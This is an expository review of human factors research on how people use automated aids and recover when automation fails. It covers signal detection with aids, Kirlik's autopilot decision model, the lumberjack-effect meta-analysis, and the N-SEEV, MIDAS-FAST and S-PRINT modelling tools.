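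A designer who has tuned an alarm perfectly on a test bench may need to raise or lower the threshold once a person is involved, depending on how many alarms that person has time for. *Systems with Human Monitors* concludes that designers can gain a great deal by considering the operator's workload when they set the automated monitor. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the same analysis found that a person with an alarm may do better than the person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

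### How well people combine advice with their own judgment

Even a well-tuned aid can add only so much. Researchers measure a detector's sensitivity by d′, the distance between the bell curves for signal and noise in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means guessing. Meyer and Kuchar computed the highest d′ that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together, and found that this formula comes close:

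d′(team) = √[d′(person)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(person) × d′(aid)]

If a person and an aid each have a d′ of 1, the best they can do together is about 1.3. If the person's d′ stays at 1 but the aid's is only 0.5, they reach about 1.08, so the aid adds little. If the aid's is 2, they reach about 2.06, and the person adds almost nothing. These upper limits assume that the person and the aid make their errors independently and that the person weighs the aid's advice perfectly. Trusting a weak aid too much makes a person do worse than they would alone, while a person who trusts a strong aid too little does worse than the aid would by itself.

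*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) tested how close people come to ideal use of an aid. In three experiments, 113 participants judged whether an image of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange, both with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3). The paper compared their performance with seven ways of combining a person's judgment with the aid's. The most efficient weights each judgment by its sensitivity. A much cruder method always uses the judgment of the better detector. The two least efficient settle disagreements by chance, either by flipping a coin or by siding with the aid 93% of the time.

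In the first experiment, the aid raised participants' detection of orange images from 82% to 90% and lowered their false-alarm rate from 14% to 10%. But the pairs performed most like the two least efficient methods, and their d′ was about 0.3 lower than if the better detector had made every decision. The aid is a clear success if the baseline is the unaided person, as it was for Wickens and Dixon, but the pairs did worse than the aid would have done alone.

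Participants probably leaned towards the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. This fits their answers better than the idea that they settled disagreements by chance. Two of the experiments also displayed how strong the aid's evidence was on each trial, but participants seem to have ignored this. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) later found similar inefficiency. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than people and aids did, so the problem isn't just that people are bad at taking advice.

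The evidence on very poor aids is mixed. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people used an aid nearly optimally when it performed close to chance, and less and less efficiently as it became more reliable. The likely reason, given in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), is that a worthless aid is best ignored, which is easy to do. Yet Meyer and Kuchar cite experiments in which people kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Ignoring a bad aid is presumably easiest for people who have only one task and time to look at the evidence, unlike the busy drone pilots.

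### The work of managing automation

An aid can also be worse than no aid even if it never makes a mistake. Kirlik (1993), in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, analyses aids that people switch on and off, such as an autopilot. The aid removes one job but adds the work of programming, engaging and disengaging it. The details are in Kirlik's 1991 technical report, whose subtitle includes the phrase "can (and should) go unused".

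The model grew out of an experiment in which one-person crews flew a simulated scout helicopter over a forest while typing instructions to four other helicopters. If nobody was steering, the scout coasted to a stop. The crews had an autopilot, which was slower than a good pilot and used more fuel, and the designers expected them to engage it whenever they had to type. None of the five crews followed this pattern. Two used the autopilot nearly all the time, one almost never used it, and two switched it on and off regardless of whether they had typing to do.

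Kirlik modelled the job as a Markov decision process. This is a set of states with actions to choose from in each, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. There are four states, because the scout is under either manual or autopilot control, and typing is either required or not. In each state, the operator chooses manual control or the autopilot. Six parameters determine the payoffs:

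- **Task:** how long typing takes, how long it is until the next typing job, and the penalty for each second that typing is delayed.
- **Aid:** how long it takes to engage, how long it takes to disengage, and how well the operator flies compared with it.

The operator earns one unit a second with the autopilot on. When flying manually, the operator earns M units a second, but nothing while typing. The operator also earns nothing while engaging the autopilot, and incurs the penalty as well if there is typing waiting to be done.

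A strategy is a choice of action for each state, so there are only 16. The computer starts with any one of them and works out its average earnings per second in the long run. It then checks, state by state, whether a different action would do better, and repeats both steps until no change helps. For a problem this small, the main results can also be checked by hand. Kirlik set the average typing job at 10 seconds, the average gap between jobs at 40 seconds and the time to disengage at one second. Take an operator who flies 40% better than the autopilot, so that M is 1.4, and assume that delaying the typing carries no penalty:

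- **Always use the autopilot:** 1 unit a second.
- **Always fly by hand:** 40 seconds at 1.4 and 10 seconds at zero, or 56 units in 50 seconds. That is 1.12 a second.
- **Engage the autopilot only to type:** 56 units from flying by hand and 10 from the autopilot, or 66 units in 51 seconds plus the time taken to engage it.

If engaging the autopilot takes one second, the third strategy earns about 1.27 a second and is the best, as the designers expected. If it takes ten seconds, that strategy earns only 1.08 a second, and the operator should leave the autopilot off and let the helicopter stop during typing. The break-even point is just under eight seconds (Kirlik's discussion puts it at about seven), and the real autopilot took roughly eight seconds to engage.

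Urgent typing shifts the balance much further. If each second of delay carries a penalty of five units, the autopilot has to engage within about a second and a half to be worth using for typing. If it is slower, the operator should stay in autopilot throughout when M is below 1.25 and in manual control when M is above 1.25. Three of the five crews had done roughly that. Kirlik concludes that they may have been acting sensibly, given a badly designed system.

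This explanation is tentative because Kirlik built the model after seeing the results, had only five crews to explain, and could not measure the penalty for delay. The report also doesn't give each crew's M, so it is unclear whether the mode those three crews settled on was the right one. The more useful result, for designers, is that making this autopilot quicker to engage could have improved it more than making it fly better.

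Kirlik's autopilot never fails, and monitoring it takes no effort. Real aids can fail, so people have to monitor them. In the drone experiment, pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent 19% of the quiet periods looking at the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots with no alarm, but they caught no more failures than the pilots with no alarm did.

A rule by Jessie Yang, which Schuler sets out, combines the effort of checking with the chance that an alarm is false. It assumes that checking always reveals the truth. The operator should check an alarm when the probability that it is true lies between these limits:

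- **Lower limit:** cost of checking ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)
- **Upper limit:** 1 − cost of checking ÷ (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

It is better to obey the alarm without checking above the upper limit, and to ignore it below the lower limit. If the four values are all 1, the limits are 25% and 75% when checking costs 0.5, and 5% and 95% when it costs 0.1. In an experiment with 125 participants, behaviour moved towards this rule with practice, though Schuler says the rule needs more testing.

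The same rule can be applied when a miss would be disastrous. If the cost of checking stays at 0.5 and the cost of a miss rises from 1 to 99, the lower limit falls from 25% to 0.5%, so the operator should check even an alarm that has only a one in 200 chance of being true. Neither the 0.70 crossover nor Kirlik's model includes the cost of a disastrous failure. The crossover comes from experiments in which aids fail often and performance is averaged over many trials. An aid that is 98% reliable is well above the crossover, yet the hypothetical autopilot for the robotic arm lost time on average at that reliability because each failure took so much time.

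Including such a cost in Kirlik's model would take only one more term. Suppose the autopilot takes one second to engage, typing can wait, and M is 1.4, so the best strategy is to use the autopilot while typing. If the autopilot crashed the helicopter once in every 100,000 seconds of use (about 28 hours), that strategy would lose its advantage once the cost of a crash exceeded the value of about 22 hours of autopilot flying. A helicopter is surely worth more than that, but an experiment with 30-minute sessions would be very unlikely to reveal the crash rate.

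## How much worse is recovery at higher degrees of automation?

The robotic arm calculation used invented rates for how often operators fail to prevent a collision, 50% with the autopilot and 20% with the guidance line. To replace them, a designer needs to know how operators' response to failures changes as the machine takes over more of the task. Recovery tends to get worse, but the pooled results don't show by how much.

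Most of that evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it as their test of the lumberjack effect.

### Turning experiments into ranks

The 18 experiments measured performance in many ways, such as the seconds needed to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision. Few of them reported effect sizes, so the researchers could not average the results in the usual way. Instead, they ranked the designs in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed. Designs shared a performance rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

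*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify it, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the one-minute repair. A quarter of the students worked without help. Each of the others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also recommended what to do, or one that also carried out its recommendation once the student agreed.

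After two hours with their aids, the students had to manage without them. Those who had used the diagnosing or the recommending aid now kept the oxygen level within its limits much better than in their first session without an aid, presumably because they had practised. Those who had used the acting aid did slightly worse than in their first session. That gives these ranks:

| Aid | Degree of automation | Performance after returning to manual control (3 = best) |
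|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 1 | 2.5 |
| Diagnoses and recommends | 2 | 2.5 |
| Diagnoses, recommends and acts | 3 | 1 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. It compares the designs two at a time. The acting aid is more automated than each of the other aids and has a worse performance rank than each, which makes two reversals. The other two aids tie on performance, and no pair agrees, so the score is −2. The divisor is the square root of the number of pairs (3) times the number of pairs without a tie on performance (2):

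tau = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82

The meta-analysis gives this figure for the experiment. The researchers then averaged the taus, weighting every experiment equally, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they predicted.

### The pooled results

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Rose with automation | Little or no change | Fell with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
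| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The routine benefit is the best supported of these results. Only one experiment contradicted it, a study of drone routing by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (tau = −0.82).

The evidence on workload is much weaker. Workload fell on average as the degree of automation rose, but a fall of this size could easily be chance. The meta-analysis gives a p-value of 0.056 for the average, whereas its test statistic (t = −1.28 with 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. In two experiments, workload rose steeply with the degree of automation (taus of +0.80 and +0.91), perhaps because managing an aid is itself work, as it was for Kirlik's helicopter crews.

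The average for returning to manual control is statistically significant in the researchers' one-sided test (p = 0.03). A two-sided test, which allows that automation might help recovery, would give a p-value of about 0.06. At least three of the nine experiments used versions of the same life-support simulation, so the results are less independent than the test assumes.

Two of the nine taus were positive. One was only +0.025, and the other, +0.33, came from work by Lorenz and colleagues in 2002. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from the same research group, in which participants whose aid acted on its own unless they vetoed it coped better with a complete breakdown than participants whose aid only diagnosed and recommended. The participants with the veto had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, which may be why. But time pressure differed between the groups and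 everyone was improving with practice, so the cause is uncertain.

In the meta-analysis, "returning to manual control" covers only complete breakdowns, where the aid stops and the person has to do the job by hand. If the aid gives wrong advice and the person follows it, or if it stays silent and the person misses the problem, the mistake counts as a sign of lost situation awareness. The robotic-arm experiment by Li and colleagues therefore contributes a tau of −1 to the average for situation awareness and is left out of the average for returning to manual control.

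This matters for a cost model because a person has to notice a failure before correcting it. The −0.34 describes how well people do the job after they take over from the automation, and has little bearing on whether they would have noticed an autopilot flying smoothly towards a table.

### Does the penalty jump when the machine starts choosing?

According to the meta-analysis, recovery gets much worse when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared designs on either side of that boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for returning to manual control, compared with −0.34 for returning to manual control across all the experiments. The researchers attribute this to people staying engaged with the system when they still choose the actions. They advise designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying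 out actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern.

The −0.90 is weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments have an entry for returning to manual control. The entries are the −0.82 worked out above and a −1, and both come from the same laboratory in Berlin and the same life-support simulation. The experiment behind the −1 compared only two aids, so a single significant difference was enough to produce a perfect correlation.

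Neither experiment shows that recovery gets sharply worse when automation goes from diagnosing to choosing actions. In the one by Manzey and colleagues, the recommending aid already chose the actions, yet its users did about as well without it as users of the diagnosing aid did without theirs. Only users of the aid that also carried out the actions did worse, and only on one of three performance measures, when the researchers compared them with the other two groups combined. The researchers call this evidence weak. The other experiment compared only a diagnosing aid and an acting aid, so it cannot separate the effect of choosing actions from the effect of carrying them out. Its participants had the most trouble taking over after being awake for more than 20 hours.

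If anything, these two experiments suggest that recovery worsens mainly when automation goes from choosing actions to carrying them out. That would make sense for this task, because only the aid that carried out actions took over manual control of the oxygen level, so its users had gone two hours without practising it.

Experiments in which the aid gave wrong information provide better support for the boundary. In one, described by Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. Both versions helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop in performance was larger with the version that made recommendations. Similarly, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that wrong advice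 in a military command task did the most harm when the aid recommended one specific decision.

The life-support experiment went the other way on this point too. Near the end of their time with the aids, the students received one wrong diagnosis. It misled 43% of those with the diagnosing aid, 50% of those with the recommending aid and 36% of those with the acting aid. Only 7% of students with no aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Having an aid therefore made a large difference, but the degree of automation had no detectable effect. Each group had only 14 students, though, so the gap between 36% and 50% is two people.

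Of the 18 students who were fooled, 11 had looked at every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so more checking would not have helped them. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, which suggests that they looked without taking in what they saw. A model that assumes operators notice a fault whenever they look at the right instrument would not account for these failures.

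### Is lost situation awareness the cause?

As Wickens concedes, the correlation between lost situation awareness and poor recovery does not show that one causes the other. It also rests on at most seven of the 18 experiments, since the rest did not measure both. The meta-analysis highlights two experiments with both a large trade-off between routine performance and recovery and a clear loss of situation awareness. But the experiment with the largest trade-off, with taus of +1 and −1, found no change in situation awareness.

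Automation could also harm situation awareness and recovery separately, for example by leaving people out of practice as well as less aware of what is happening. More recently, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* still presents the link between the two as a theory. A model that uses situation awareness to predict recovery therefore relies on a link that the pooled data do not establish.

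### Students and professionals

Most of these results come from students doing laboratory tasks that take only a few hours to learn. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They list the taus from the four and see little sign of the lumberjack effect. However, their list leaves out some evidence for the effect. It includes Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment only as a routine benefit, because the meta-analysis has no failure entry for that experiment, but its professional pilots did show the trade-off. None of the 18 experiments gave participants practice with failing automation beforehand, so the results may overstate the penalty for people who have had such training.

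Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect in licensed nuclear crews following realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and failure performance did not appear. In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the study did not measure routine performance. The situation awareness questionnaire covered which plant readings were important, but not what state the plant was in. The failure was in a plant valve rather than the automation, which raises a separate dispute about what counts as an automation failure. The crews also reported more trouble staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning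 held to their conclusion in a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Their earlier experiment, described in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), also supports them. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient with no effect on failure performance, though most of the participants were engineers working alone. The objections are good reasons to doubt that the penalty is zero for expert crews, but they provide little evidence that it is large, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

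### Why a tau cannot go into a cost model

A tau of −0.34 means only that designs with more automation tended to rank lower on recovery. It does not mean that recovery is 34% worse, or that people fail to recover 34% of the time. Tau therefore can't serve as either input to the expected-value rule, which multiplies the cost of an uncorrected failure by its probability.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are. The acting aid cut the average time to identify a fault from about 28 seconds to 21, but the ranks would have been the same if it had cut the time to two seconds. Sample size also affects the ranks, because a real difference counts as a tie if the experiment was too small to detect it.

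Invented figures for the robotic arm show how much this matters. Suppose that designs with low, medium and high degrees of automation save six, eight and ten minutes on a good run. The guidance is wrong on one run in a hundred, and a collision costs 1,000 minutes, as before. Here are three possible patterns of recovery:

| Failures not corrected in time (low, medium, high) | Minutes gained per run (low, medium, high) | Best design |
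|---|---|---|
| 10%, 12%, 14% | 4.9, 6.7, 8.5 | High |
| 10%, 20%, 80% | 4.9, 5.9, 1.9 | Medium |
| 10%, 60%, 70% | 4.9, 1.9, 2.9 | Low |

If an experiment were large enough to detect all the differences, every row would have a tau of +1 for routine performance and −1 for recovery, even though the best design differs from row to row.

The meta-analysis includes a diagram of smooth, hypothetical curves in which routine performance rises with automation, while failure performance stays level for a while and then drops. If real curves had that shape, the best design would sit just before the drop, but the researchers say that they cannot infer the real shape from their ranks. They doubt the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best because they conclude that each step up seems to add some risk, but their data are too coarse to support that conclusion either. In the life-support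 experiment, the step from diagnosing to recommending had no visible effect on recovery.

A cost model needs the raw figures behind the ranks. In the life-support experiment, students with an aid ordered the right repair for nearly 100% of faults when the aid was right, compared with about 91% for students without one. When the aid was wrong, students with it ordered the right repair for 57% of faults, compared with 93% for those without it. If correct repairs were all that mattered, an aid would be worth having as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five.

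The 57% in this estimate comes from a first failure, and students whose aid was wrong that often would soon have learned to check it more carefully. The figure is also imprecise, particularly for a single aid. Seven of the 14 students with the recommending aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, which is compatible with a true rate from 23% to 77%. If each uncorrected failure loses 1,000 minutes, the average loss per failure could be anywhere from 230 to 770 minutes.

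## How do Sebok and Wickens's tools predict the response to a failure?

Experiments can measure recovery rates only for systems that already exist, at least as simulators. *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (Sebok and Wickens, 2017) describes three software tools for predicting how people will cope with failures in untested designs. The Automation Design Advisor Tool (ADAT) rates flight management systems, the computers that help pilots plan and fly a route. MIDAS-FAST simulates an astronaut operating a robotic arm. S-PRINT simulates an astronaut who is operating the arm and monitoring the cabin's life-support system when some of the automation fails.

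The tools predict behaviour, such as how many seconds pass before an operator notices a fault. None of them combines the benefits of automation and the cost of its failures into a single expected value, so the designer has to weigh the two. Sebok and Wickens point to Sheridan and Parasuraman for that step, and suggest that it may favour a high degree of automation in a photocopier or other office equipment.

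Sebok and Wickens list four design responses. A designer can accept a high degree of automation where failures do little harm. A designer can also automate less if the smaller failure penalty is worth the extra work, for instance by keeping a diagnostic aid but leaving the decision to the person. Greater transparency might reduce or even remove the failure penalty without giving up any of the routine benefit. The fourth response is training, and Sebok and Wickens think that experiencing a failure in a simulator teaches operators more than a warning that one could happen.

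### How N-SEEV turns glances into a delay

All three tools use N-SEEV to predict whether and when a person notices a failure. N-SEEV builds on SEEV, an older model of where people look. Before NASA's researchers added SEEV to MIDAS, the simulation software behind MIDAS-FAST, modellers had to enter the scan pattern themselves. *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which an airline captain looks through the left front window 90% of the time during landing. An experienced pilot supplied the figures. Such a pattern can reproduce known behaviour but can't predict how a new display would change it.

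SEEV instead calculates the chance of looking at an area from four properties:

P(area) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the area, and the small letters are weights for how much each property matters. Gore and colleagues score the properties as follows:

- Salience (S) is how strongly a change stands out. It runs from 1, for a change that adds no brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. An area with no such event has no salience.
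- Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes there. It equals the angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. It is the only property that makes a look less likely.
- Expectancy (EX) is how much the person expects to see something new, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual stand-in for it is the rate at which events occur in the area. An altimeter that falls at a constant rate has an expectancy of zero, because the pilot already knows what it will show.
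- Value (V) is the importance of each task multiplied by how relevant the area is to it, added up over all the tasks. If avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2, and the front window's relevance to them is 0.6 and 0.1, the window's value is 0.5.

The result is a score rather than a probability, since it can be greater than 1 or less than 0, so a simulation has to convert the scores of competing areas into probabilities.

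*NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) applies the N-SEEV model to the flight deck. N-SEEV adds to SEEV an event that interrupts routine scanning. A simulated eye moves around the displays according to SEEV. At some point the event appears, with its own salience, expectancy and value, and the program records how long the eye takes to reach it. The delay is short if the eye is nearby and longer if it is on the other side of the cockpit, so in their work on black swans, Wickens and colleagues ran each condition 1,000 times to get a spread of delays.

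They assumed two looks a second and counted an event as missed if the eye had not reached it within 7.5 seconds. They gave a black swan an expectancy of 0 and an event that followed an earlier failure an expectancy of 0.2. They acknowledge that they had no firm basis for the 7.5 seconds except that it fitted the data best.

### What changes when the autopilot takes over

Sebok and Wickens give two reasons why operators using the autopilot look less often at the display that would show the robotic arm going astray. An operator who steers by hand sees the picture change with every push of the controls and needs those changes to decide what to do next, but the autopilot moves the arm more smoothly, so there is less to see. After a run of good flights, the operator also has less reason to expect a fault. Both reduce expectancy in the model.

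Wickens explains that each degree of automation gives the displays different event rates and values, which changes how the operator scans them. The scanning pattern determines how long the operator takes, on average, to look at the display where the error is visible. The longer this takes, the more likely it is that the arm will have hit something. Operators seldom look at a display at the edge of view where little happens, even if its contents are important.

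To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose the operator has three displays: a target view for steering, a clearance view off to one side that would show the arm nearing the table, and a life-support panel. All the weights are 1, and salience is zero because nothing is flashing. Each display's share of looks is its score divided by the sum of all three scores. Effort is fixed in this example, although the real model recalculates it after every eye movement.

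| Display | Effort | Value | Expectancy by hand | Share of looks by hand | Expectancy on autopilot | Share of looks on autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target view | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 62.5% | 0.4 | 70% |
| Clearance view | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 25% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Life-support panel | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.5% | 0.3 | 20% |

When the operator flies by hand, the clearance view scores 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.8 out of a total of 3.2, so it gets a quarter of the looks. On autopilot it scores 0.2 out of 2.0, so it gets a tenth. If the operator makes two looks a second, each independent of the last, it takes an average of two seconds to look at the clearance view by hand and five seconds on autopilot. The chance of not looking there in 7.5 seconds, or 15 looks, is about 1% by hand (0.75^15) and about 21% on autopilot (0.9^15).

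The same arithmetic can compare some of the design responses:

| Design | Change for the clearance view | Share of looks | Average delay | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot as above | None | 10% | 5.0 s | 21% |
| Clearance view moved closer to the target view | Effort falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 25% | 2.0 s | 1% |
| Operator has met a failure in training | Expectancy rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 22% | 2.3 s | 3% |
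| Warning flashes on the clearance view | Salience rises from 0 to 4 | 70% | 0.7 s | Almost none |

In this example, moving the display cancels the whole effect of the autopilot without harming routine performance. Steelman-Allen (2011), in *Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces*, gives similar advice after two experiments with alerts: critical alerts that people do not expect should go close to the central display, but away from anything else that moves. The result for the flashing warning is probably too optimistic, because even a salient alert may go unnoticed, depending on the task and on what else is on the display (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*). A warning can also fail at the same time as the guidance, as it did in the robotic-arm experiment.

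The training result depends on a guess, because N-SEEV can calculate how much a rise in expectancy helps, but not how much an afternoon in a simulator will raise it or how long the rise will last. Steelman-Allen describes the model's parameter values as heuristic and says that either the experimenter or an expert in the job chooses them. The results also depend on the cutoff. If it were five seconds instead of 7.5, the operator in the example would miss 35% of failures on autopilot, and if it were ten seconds, the operator would miss 12%.

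N-SEEV also treats looking at something as noticing it, so it would not predict the errors of the life-support students who looked at the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. It does not cover diagnosing or correcting a failure after someone has noticed it.

Even so, a model like this can flag possible problems with a procedure before anyone has tried it. Wickens and colleagues used it to assess proposed changes to air traffic control in which pilots would watch a traffic display and keep their own distance from other aircraft. The model predicted that a lone pilot doing this would miss 52% of completely unexpected events outside the window, and 83% if the pilot was also dealing with an engine failure. The researchers represented the engine failure by narrowing the pilot's field of view.

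### MIDAS-FAST

MIDAS-FAST connects a simulated operator, MORRIS, to a simulated robotic arm, BORIS. BORIS, which NASA already used to train astronauts, has a generic arm in a virtual room with seven cameras, and the operator can display three of their views at once. According to Sebok and colleagues, MORRIS sends the commands that an astronaut would give with the hand controllers. BORIS then moves the arm and updates the camera views and position readings, which MORRIS uses to choose the next command.

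Three models inside MORRIS produce those commands. A decision model chooses where to move the arm, which control mode to use and which cameras to display. Some of its choices follow fixed rules, such as changing to slow movement within 1.6 metres of the target. Others depend on how useful each option is as the arm moves. The second model, FORT, estimates how hard it is to work with each camera view, for instance when the arm moves on the screen in a different direction from the operator's hand. The third, SEEV, directs the simulated eyes.

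These models affect one another. A view that is hard to work with gets a low value, so the simulated operator seldom looks at it. MORRIS can therefore concentrate on the final approach to a target and neglect the view that shows the arm's elbow about to hit something. This mistake can arise from these interactions without the modeller programming it in.

Users first describe a scenario by choosing the mission, such as moving to a destination or gripping an object, and placing tables and no-fly zones in the room. They decide which functions to automate and how, and set the operator's skill level to novice, experienced or expert. They also enter the automation's reliability and the type of failure. A hazard warning might fail to activate or give a false alarm, a recommendation might be worse than what the operator is already doing, or the autopilot might choose and follow a wrong path.

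The program then shows the mission as it unfolds and saves its predictions to data files. The predictions Sebok and colleagues list are the arm's trajectory, the response to the automation failure, workload, situation awareness, camera choices and visual scanning. A user can see from these how long the mission took and whether the simulated operator missed the failure.

Users decide which of these outcomes matters most, such as speed, reliability or low workload. Suppose the autopilot takes eight minutes and the operator misses 20% of wrong paths, while the guidance line takes 11 minutes and the operator misses 5%. A user who simulates only missions with correct coordinates will choose the autopilot, but one who simulates only failures will choose the guidance line. To weigh the time saved against the missed errors, the user would need to know how often failures occur and how bad a collision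 would be, and MIDAS-FAST does not estimate either.

Sebok and Wickens say that the realism added by connecting the operator model to a working simulator can make predictions more accurate but may also make the tool harder to use. S-PRINT, their next project, simulates the arm's operator without that connection.

### S-PRINT

S-PRINT represents a job as a network of tasks, such as planning the arm's route, following it and scanning the life-support display. Each task has a range of possible completion times and levels of accuracy, which the developers took from interviews with experts. The program draws a time for each task and moves on to whichever comes next until the scenario ends. Repeating the simulation many times shows the average response to a failure and how much the response is likely to vary.

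In *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses* (2015), Sebok, Wickens and Sargent built S-PRINT around a worst case on a long space mission. An astronaut is carrying a colleague on the robotic arm while monitoring the cabin's atmosphere. On the International Space Station, ground staff help with that monitoring, but on a distant mission their messages would arrive too late. The astronaut is tired when the automation fails, and suddenly has more to do than one person can manage.

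The program adjusts the basic task times and accuracy for fatigue. For example, it models performance as 35% worse immediately after waking, with half of that loss recovered after 15 minutes and all of it after 30. Another component predicts which task an overloaded astronaut will do next from how interesting, important, difficult and salient each one is. A repair may have to wait while the astronaut finishes something else, so the predicted recovery time depends on the astronaut's other tasks as well as the fault.

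A separate component handles automation failures by applying a penalty that lengthens task times. In the 2015 paper, the penalty is the sum of three equally weighted numbers. The first two rise with the degree of automation and with its reliability, since people are less prepared for the failure of a system that nearly always works. The third is added when nothing alerts the operator to the failure, as when a display keeps showing bad data after its sensor fails instead of going blank.

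Sebok and Wickens listed four factors in 2017. They kept the degree of automation and reliability, but replaced the absence of an alert with the salience of the failure indication, which can take more than two values. They also added the type of failure, meaning whether the aid gives wrong advice or unexpectedly gives none. The alert penalty had partly combined salience and type of failure, because missing advice tends to be obvious while wrong advice often looks normal. But an aid might also stop working without the operator realising, or show a wrong diagnosis next to a message that one of its sensors has failed.

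The difference may be partly in how the papers describe the tool, since users of the 2015 version already chose a specific failure and entered how salient its indication was. The later list at least shows that two equally salient failures may need different responses. Someone who receives no advice knows that they have to find the fault themselves, while someone who receives wrong advice first has to work out that it is wrong.

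Equal weights are questionable here, though they are a reasonable starting point when nobody knows which factor matters most. Sebok and Wickens say that degree of automation, reliability and salience can each be rated on an ordinal scale, which only ranks designs. Adding the ranks together assumes that the distances between them are known, and the meta-analysis behind the degree-of-automation penalty can't provide those distances.

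The weights can decide which design looks better. Suppose each of the 2015 factors adds a penalty of either 0 or 1. A highly reliable autopilot with a failure alert gets 1 for degree of automation, 1 for reliability and 0 for the alert. An equally reliable guidance line with no alert gets 0, 1 and 1, so both total 2. If the lack of an alert counts double, the guidance line has the larger penalty, at 3, but if the degree of automation counts double, the autopilot does.

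A simple sum also leaves out interactions between the factors. In the N-SEEV illustration, a flashing warning would prevent nearly all misses whether or not the autopilot was on, reducing the miss rate by about 21 percentage points on autopilot but only one point when flying by hand, because the operator was already looking. In a sum, the alert takes the same amount off both penalties. The sum also combines problems that affect different parts of the response. A missing alert should delay noticing the failure, but there is no obvious reason for it to slow a repair that has already begun.

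The reliability penalty makes each failure worse as the automation becomes more reliable, but a more reliable aid can still require less total repair time because it fails less often. For example, if a repair takes 60 seconds after a 99% reliable aid fails and 40 seconds after a 90% reliable aid fails, then 1,000 uses lead to 600 seconds of repairs with the first aid (ten failures) and 4,000 seconds with the second (100 failures). S-PRINT users have to multiply repair time by the number of failures themselves, because they decide whether a failure occurs in a given run. A user who runs only failure scenarios might wrongly conclude that the less reliable aid is preferable.

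Users of the tools also have to decide what counts as a failure, which is harder for automation that recommends actions. Sebok and Wickens note that a diagnosis eventually proves right or wrong, but a recommendation also depends on the values the system assigns to the possible outcomes. A physician who accepts a program's diagnosis may still reject its advice to operate, because the physician gives more weight than the program does to avoiding unnecessary surgery. The physician would count the advice as a failure but the program's designer would not, so they could enter different reliabilities for the same program.

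S-PRINT also has a scenario with three fire-protection systems: a smoke detector, a detector with a map of the smoke, and a detector with both the map and a sprinkler. Sebok and colleagues used this scenario to test an early version of S-PRINT with ten people at NASA's Johnson Space Center. One of them got identical results for very different fatigue conditions, apparently because two similar menus were easy to confuse. The developers separated the menus and added a help system. Novices can now compare ready-made scenarios, but an expert still has to write out the operator's tasks for each mode of any new automation.

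### ADAT

ADAT, which Sebok and Wickens present as the earliest of the three projects, deals with a less obvious kind of failure. A flight management system has many modes, and the same pilot action can have different effects depending on the mode. The system sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilot, and usually indicates this with only a three- or four-letter code. A pilot who misses the code may think the automation has failed when the aircraft does something unexpected, even if the system is working as designed.

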